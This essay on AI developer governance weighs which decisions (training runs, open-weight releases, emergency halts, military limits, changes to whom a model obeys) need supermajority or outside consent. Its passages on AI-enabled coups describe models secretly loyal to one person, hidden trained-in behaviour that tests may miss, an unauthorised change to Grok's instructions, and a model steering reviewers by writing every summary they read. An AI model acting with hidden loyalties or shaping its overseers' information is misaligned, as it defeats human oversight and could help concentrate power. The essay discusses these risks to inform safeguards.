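In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) argue that even a determined body may defeat its own purpose. They compare OpenAI and Anthropic with Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted an independent board that chose its own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission.

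In 2021 the independent board of Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that several American states responded by selling almost $1 billion of pension investments in Unilever, and that Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion over the following months. In 2022 Unilever overrode the board and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. Unilever later split off its entire ice cream business.

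Ben & Jerry's independent board was responsible for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, while Unilever controlled financial and operational decisions. They clashed partly because Unilever treated the sale of the Israeli rights as a business decision and the board treated it as a matter of mission. The board sued, but a judge refused to block the deal while the case was pending, and the two sides settled.

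Fried and Reiter conclude that such guardians can harm both the investors and the mission. The figures are weaker evidence of harm to investors than they appear, because Unilever also faced rising costs in 2021 and alarmed its shareholders in January 2022 with a failed bid for another company's consumer health business. The harm to the mission is clearer. Fried sees the same pattern in OpenAI's dismissal of Altman in 2023, which ended with Altman back in charge and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him gone.

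With only three companies to compare, including Anthropic, the pattern could easily be a coincidence. The Ben & Jerry's board's powers may also have been too weak, since Unilever got around them. A refusal that lasts only a year could still be valuable at an AI developer. If a panel delayed the publication of a hacking model by 12 months, hospitals could repair their software in that time, even if the company eventually won.

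### When nobody can overrule the panel

The opposite danger is entrenchment, in which a body keeps its power no matter how badly it uses that power. The panel might refuse every model because its members fear blame for a disaster but not for a missed cure. A government or a rival company might win over enough members to control it. If members choose their own successors, these faults could last for decades. Fried told Gioino that people designing such a body should "imagine successors who are not as congenial".

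Fried's answer is to let a large majority of investors remove the guardians. They would still influence the company, but they would back down before going too far. Fried therefore preferred Anthropic's arrangement as it stood in June 2026, when a supermajority of investors could end the Trust. (It is not publicly known what majority could do so since the public offering.)

This works well if the guardians' main fault is likely to be indifference to cost. It works badly for a dangerous model that would make a lot of money, because investors would press hardest for the release that the panel most needs to refuse. Even an honest person using an override can undo most of the panel's benefit. The earlier panel can serve as an example. It has seven reviewers, each right 80% of the time, and needs six approvals. The assumptions about unsafe models and how harmful mistakes are stay the same.

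| Who can reverse a refusal | Unsafe models released | Safe models refused | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.04% | 42.3% | 0.42 |
| One person who is right 80% of the time | 20.0% | 8.5% | 20.1 |
| A second panel, by six votes of seven | 0.07% | 17.9% | 0.24 |

If one person can override the panel, that person releases a fifth of the unsafe models, so the panel makes almost no difference to how many unsafe models are released. Giving the override to a second panel with the same strict rule works better than having no override, because the second panel approves many safe models that the first panel blocked and very few unsafe ones. But its members would have to examine the model afresh.

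BRP Group, the company in the 2026 Delaware case, adopted a different override after a shareholder sued. It could act without the consent of its earlier owners if its independent directors decided, unanimously and in good faith, that the action was in the best interests of the company and its shareholders. An AI developer could copy the unanimity requirement, but its directors would have to judge whether a release is safe, because a release can be very good for shareholders and still be too dangerous for everyone else.

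A developer could also separate the power to replace the panel from the power to reverse its decisions. Investors or a court might remove members for misconduct or persistent neglect, but the new members would have to consider afresh any model the old panel had refused. Fixed terms would let the company regularly replace poorly chosen members. The arrangement could also expire after, say, ten years unless both the panel and the shareholders renewed it. If they disagreed, there would be a gap in protection, so the charter would have to specify who approved releases until they agreed.

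## Which decisions belong on the list?

Wider consent is easiest to justify for a decision that nobody can undo, that could badly hurt people outside the company, that depends on values as much as facts, and that can wait. Publishing the parameters of a very capable model usually fits this description, while an emergency halt hardly fits it. The other decisions about a model meet some of these conditions but not others.

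### Four criteria

**Irreversibility** matters because people who wait may learn something. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that people who expect to learn more should be more reluctant to take a step they cannot reverse, even if they don't mind risk. For example, a model might have an 80% chance of doing good and a 20% chance of doing serious harm. Testing it for a year would reveal which, but would mean forgoing a year's benefits. The company could also offer the model as a service now and, if it proved harmful, withdraw it after it had done a tenth of the damage.

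| Choice | If the model is beneficial (80%) | If it is harmful (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the parameters now | +10 | −30 | +2 |
| Test for a year, then publish only if beneficial | +9 | 0 | +7.2 |
| Offer it as a service, withdraw it if harmful | +10 | −3 | +7.4 |

Waiting is much better than publishing now, and would be better even if the tests had only a one in seven chance of revealing the danger. The service is also much better than publishing now if it is as useful as the published parameters, though that assumption may be too generous. But publishing now has a positive expected value, so managers who looked only at that figure would go ahead.

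**Harm to outsiders** affects who should agree to a decision. Shareholders can accept a risk to their own money, and a company can compensate customers for small losses. But it cannot compensate people who die, or pay for damage that exceeds its assets. Amodei argues that AI companies should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, but that liability alone cannot ensure safety. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees that liability is not enough, because it does not fully align a company's incentives with the public's.

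As in the flood-barrier example, experts can judge questions of fact, such as what a model can do, but a wider body should decide questions of value, such as how much danger strangers must bear.

**Delay** can make treatments arrive late, drive customers away and let rivals catch up. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. A body that slow could set a yearly limit on risk but could not approve an urgent security fix in time. The burden also depends on how often approval is required. A two-week approval once a year is a small burden, but two weeks before each of 20 updates would add up to 40 weeks.

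### Starting a frontier training run

In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. The company had decided that its next generation of models required better alignment and better protection against parameter theft than it had at the time. According to the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident or suspected incident prompted the delay. Lotz reported that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

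A six-week delay may be expensive for Anthropic and still do little to slow the technology. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland writes for, thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can presumably use better methods when the run starts. The delay may still serve its purpose, since Anthropic mainly wanted time to work on security and alignment.

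A consent rule for training runs seems better suited to preventing a badly protected run than to slowing progress in general. To slow progress, Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research.

Managers have a reasonable claim to decide alone when to start a training run. Nobody knows beforehand what the model will be able to do, so outside reviewers would have little to examine. Managers also follow their rivals closely. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, offers illustrative odds: things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic moves quickly, but 60% if Anthropic stops and somebody else moves quickly instead. On those odds, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. If slowing down together would raise the chance to 95%, a company should pause first only if its example had more than a 57% chance of persuading the others. On the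 same figures, a rule that made every developer slow down could raise the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 95%.

A supermajority would be most useful when a developer wants to start a training run without meeting its own standards. Refusing is easier before the company has spent the money, because afterwards managers will want to sell the result. Starting is also hard to undo, since nobody can retrieve parameters that a thief has copied. Requiring five of seven directors to approve such a start would make it harder for managers to hurry a run, while leaving them free to delay one.

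The case for outside consent is that outsiders can't easily check a company's claims about its own caution. One commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a sham pause would probably provoke a whistleblower. That is plausible, but the chance of a whistleblower is a weak safeguard.

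In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. The plan included independent evaluators inside companies, with roughly the same access as employees, and Amodei compared them to bank supervisors. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that the industry cannot restrain itself and that bank supervisors are effective only because governments can punish banks. Karpf also noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares.

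Amodei's November proposals partly address this objection. They would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model, and would let the government block a run that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that officials can avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is so weak, but still prefers government review to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. That preference seems right for runs that could be catastrophic. For other runs, it would be enough to let managers decide and require a board supermajority when the company falls short of its own standards.

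### Using a new model to build the next one

A company could not put every internal use of a model to a vote. Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 90% of its code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026). Some of this work is routine, such as writing programs that filter data. The other extreme is full recursive self-improvement, in which models would build their own successors without human help or understanding. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks AI cannot yet do this but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to allow it.

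Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones is a small experiment in slowing this process. Amodei would like the law to require 60 to 90 days at first, and to let an agency extend the period. Lifland estimates how far each policy would delay two milestones if companies applied it to every new model:

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
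|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

These medians have wide ranges, but they suggest that a short wait for every model would slow progress more than one six-week postponement, because each late start also delays the models that follow. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Even with six more generations of Claude, which Häggström calls an optimistic assumption, the waits would total only 12 weeks.

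A waiting period needs nobody's agreement, but it ends even if nobody has examined the model. A company could therefore keep the wait in place until a supermajority of independent reviewers agreed that staff understood the model well enough to use it for this research. The same reviewers should decide which models the rule covers.

The case for outside consent is stronger than it looks to the company, because the public can't see an internal deployment the way it can see a release, but would share the consequences if self-improvement got out of control. But an outside body that had to approve ordinary research would learn many trade secrets and slow down useful safety work. Evaluators inside the company could examine the riskiest uses while limiting both problems, provided somebody outside the company could act on their warnings.

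### General release and open-weight release

Managers can reasonably decide alone whether to release an ordinary update. They can restrict or withdraw a model after a general release. Amodei argues that whether somebody can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. These are mostly questions of fact, and the developer's staff know a lot about them.

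Withdrawing a released model does not undo all the effects of its release. Competitors that trained their own models on its answers keep the benefit, and anyone who obtained working instructions for a biological weapon from it still has them. When a model first crosses a threshold for that kind of danger, the company should need approval from a supermajority of independent reviewers to release it, even if it could switch the model off the next day. An outside body would only need to set the acceptable level of risk in advance.

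Open-weight release is the clearest candidate for requiring consent from outside the company. Nobody can recall the copies, and the people most at risk may never have used the model. Delaying a release also does less harm than delaying most decisions, because the company can offer the model as a service in the meantime and learn how people misuse it. If the outside body refuses, it could reconsider a year later.

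Managers should still be free to publish weaker models. The approval required should depend on how much risk a model adds beyond those people can already download. If an attack succeeds 5% of the time with existing models and 5.1% with the new one, a long approval process would achieve little. If the new model raises the success rate to 20%, a large majority of expert reviewers should have to agree that the safeguards are adequate, because a mistaken approval couldn't be undone. An outside body would then decide whether the benefits justify the remaining danger.

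Supporters of open release can reply that secrecy has lasting effects too. It leaves a few companies in control of who may use the technology and on what terms, and that control may become harder to challenge over time. This is a much stronger reason to have an outside body consider both dangers than to leave the choice to managers, who may prefer whichever option earns the company more.

### Why one person may stop what many must agree to start

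Suppose ten engineers are watching a training run, and each has an independent 30% chance of noticing a real danger in time. If any one of them may stop the run, the chance that somebody does is 97%. If three must agree, it falls to 62%, and if six must agree, to 5%. But letting any one engineer stop the run also allows more false alarms. If each has a 1% chance per month of stopping it for no good reason, needless halts will happen slightly more than once a year.

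Letting anyone stop a run is a good rule if halts are short and cause little disruption. It gives the decision to whoever is most worried, which would be bad for releases because one mistaken person could keep a safe model from everyone indefinitely. Toyota has long let assembly workers pull a cord when they see a fault. A team leader comes to help, and the line stops if they cannot fix the problem before the car reaches a set point. OpenAI's halt system similarly acts without waiting for a vote.

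The developer also needs a rule for restarting a stopped run. The right to stop a run is nearly worthless if managers can resume it an hour later, but letting the engineer who stopped it keep it stopped would give every employee a veto over the company's work. One solution is to keep the run stopped for up to 48 hours while three reviewers who do not manage it examine the reason, with any two of them able to restart it. If they reached no decision in time, an ordinary run would resume automatically, while a run above the company's highest danger threshold would stay stopped until the majority required to start it agreed to continue.

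Making a run easy to stop could invite abuse. An employee might halt one to win a dispute over pay or to help a rival, and an intruder might do so through a stolen account. The company can deal with most of this afterwards by recording who stopped the run, refusing a second halt on the same evidence, and withdrawing the right from people who misuse it. It should not punish honest mistakes, because engineers who fear for their jobs will hesitate when they are unsure, and the first signs of real danger are often unclear.

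Abuse of the power to stop a model is more serious when customers depend on the model. A needless halt to training wastes computing time, but switching off a model that a hospital relies on could hurt patients. In September 2026, a federal appeals court took seriously the Pentagon's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). One person might therefore have the power to disable a dangerous function or stop new customers from joining, while withdrawing the model completely would require several people. If the model is already causing serious harm, one person should be able to withdraw it.

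### Changing whom a model obeys

A developer's written principles, hidden instructions and training all affect whom a model obeys. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and co-authors, argues that control over these could help a small group seize power. Coups have normally required soldiers and officials, who can refuse to take part. If AI systems did that work and obeyed one leader, far fewer people could refuse. A model could also be secretly loyal to one person while appearing to serve its users. The paper therefore proposes that no small group should be able to change a model's governing instructions on its own.

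In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. The company said that somebody had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation and got around its review process. It promised to publish the instructions and to stop employees from changing them without review.

Here a supermajority is useful mainly because it forces a conspirator to find accomplices. If each required approver has an independent 10% chance of joining a plot, the plotter's chance of success is 10% with one approver and 0.1% with three. The protection is much weaker if the plotter appointed all three, so at least one approver should come from outside the company and owe nothing to its chief executive.

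A sensible list would cover changes to whom the model obeys, to its refusal to help anyone seize power, and to any special treatment for insiders. It would also cover any governing instruction that the company wants to keep secret from its own reviewers. Requiring a supermajority or stakeholder consent for every change would be a mistake, because staff often need to alter instructions within hours, for example when users discover a trick that makes the model give dangerous advice. Staff can also reverse a bad change just as quickly. Developers could give the public more say over the model's wider values, since mistakes there are usually visible and easy to correct.

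Reviewers who approve a model's written instructions would also need access to the training process and tests for hidden behaviour, because somebody could train a secret loyalty into the model without changing the instructions. These tests may fail, which is a reason to also control who can alter training.

### Military use

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (February 2026), Amodei refused to drop two limits on the US military's use of Claude. Anthropic would not let the department, also known as the Department of Defense, use it for mass surveillance inside the United States or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The department insisted on being free to use the model for any lawful purpose. Its spokesman said it would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions, according to Common Dreams.

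In March the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which the company says cost it billions of dollars in business. The courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found that one designation was unlawful retaliation, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In September the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably grant one.

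These cases concern how the government may treat a supplier and do not settle who should limit military AI. The San Francisco judge said that this public policy question was not for the court to answer (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*).

A democratic argument supports the department's position. Voters can remove a government that misuses its weapons but not Anthropic's chief executive, and a country would be hard to defend if each of its suppliers wrote its own rules of war. Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions and said it had never objected to a particular operation.

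Anthropic's limit on weapons depends mainly on the fact that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. Amodei concedes that such weapons may eventually prove critical to national defence. A manufacturer often knows better than its customer when a product will fail, so it has good grounds to refuse a sale for that reason. Independent tests would still be more convincing than the manufacturer's word.

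The limit on surveillance is a choice about values, which an elected legislature would normally make. But Amodei argues that the law has not caught up with the technology. Officials can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble these into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The law does not yet forbid this, so a promise to obey the law offers little protection. The department would also have a conflict of interest if it alone decided how far the government may watch its citizens. So Congress should set this limit, and until it does, a company may reasonably refuse to help. People who give more weight to electoral accountability will disagree, particularly in wartime.

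A chief executive needs some freedom to negotiate, and any seller may decline a contract. Relaxing a published limit is different because a large customer can put enormous pressure on one person. If the change required a supermajority of the board, the chief executive could truthfully say that they could not make the concession alone. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that negotiators can strengthen their position by limiting their own power to concede. The supermajority rule would not have protected Anthropic from the designation, though, and consent from Congress would carry more authority than a refusal by the chief executive or the board.

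### Giving AI lasting power to decide

Mills reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, November 25, 2026) that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and think that in many cases it should. Mills cited a February interview in which Amodei favoured letting AI make decisions on which people's lives or safety depend, but also noted that Amodei expects many cases in which people will want to stay in charge even if they decide less well.

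Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" earlier in the month (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He argued that Axios had confused an AI that governs society with one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The Straits Times observed that the reply did not address Amodei's earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report.

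The three executives' views seem closer than the exchange suggests. None of them says publicly that they want AI to govern people, and all of them run businesses that automate more and more work. Amodei's distinction is useful, but many separate tasks can add up to governing. A system that allocated jobs or medical care across a country would decide for people who had never agreed to it, unlike a self-driving car, whose passengers chose to get in. In a 2024 essay, Amodei raised the possibility of an economy in which AI systems decide what to reward in people and distribute resources accordingly, which would be much closer to governing than to driving a car.

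For tasks that people can take back from an AI, delay can do more harm than deployment. If human drivers kill 100 people a year in a city and automated cars would kill 20, each year of waiting means 80 more deaths. Managers can sell such systems under ordinary safety law. But people must be able to take the task back in practice. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. A legal right to stop using the AI would mean very little if no one still knew how to do the work.

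A lasting transfer of authority over people resembles a constitutional change. It could bind generations who have no vote today, so a legislature might require a large majority twice, with an election in between. For some decisions, refusing a wiser decision-maker may also lead to deaths. People could still accept its advice while keeping the authority to reject it, though some of their decisions would be worse. A developer's board has no authority to make this choice for strangers, even if all its members agree.

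The board can decide what authority AI has inside the company. It could let a model recommend a release but forbid it from approving one, restarting a halted run or changing its successor's instructions. Human reviewers would also need some evidence that did not pass through the model, because a model that wrote every summary they read could control the decision even without the authority to make it.

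### How the decisions compare

The table gives a suggested rule for each decision, and the last column shows where reasonable people may still differ.

| Decision | Can people undo it? | Possible harm to outsiders | Facts or values? | Cost of delay | Suggested rule | Where views diverge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a frontier run | Mostly, unless somebody steals the model | Low at first, then uncertain | Mostly facts | Moderate or high | Managers; board supermajority if the company misses its own standards | Whether government should be able to refuse |
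| First use of a frontier model to improve later ones | Less easily as its successors improve | Very high in the worst case | Both | High | Waiting period, then a supermajority of reviewers | How long to wait, and whether outsiders must agree |
| General release | Mostly | Varies; very high for weapons knowledge | Mostly facts, within a public limit | High | Managers; supermajority of reviewers at a new danger threshold | Who sets the limit |
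| Open-weight release of a dangerous model | No | High | Both | Lower, if a service is available | Supermajority of reviewers, plus an outside body | Misuse against concentrated control |
| Emergency halt | Yes | Low in training, higher for a service people rely on | Facts | Very high | One person | How to deter abuse |
| Restart after a halt | Only until harm occurs | As high as the original danger | Mostly facts | Moderate | Independent reviewers; the original majority for the most dangerous runs | Whether a halt should lapse |
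| Changing whom a model obeys | Usually, unless the change helps somebody keep power | Very high | Mostly values | Low, except for urgent fixes | Supermajority, including an outsider | How much to publish |
| Relaxing limits on military use | Partly | Very high | Both | High in wartime | Legislature sets the limits; board supermajority to relax the company's own | Whether a company may be stricter than the law |
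| Giving AI lasting authority over people | Perhaps not | Very high | Mostly values | Disputed | Public institutions, by more than one vote | When automation becomes government |
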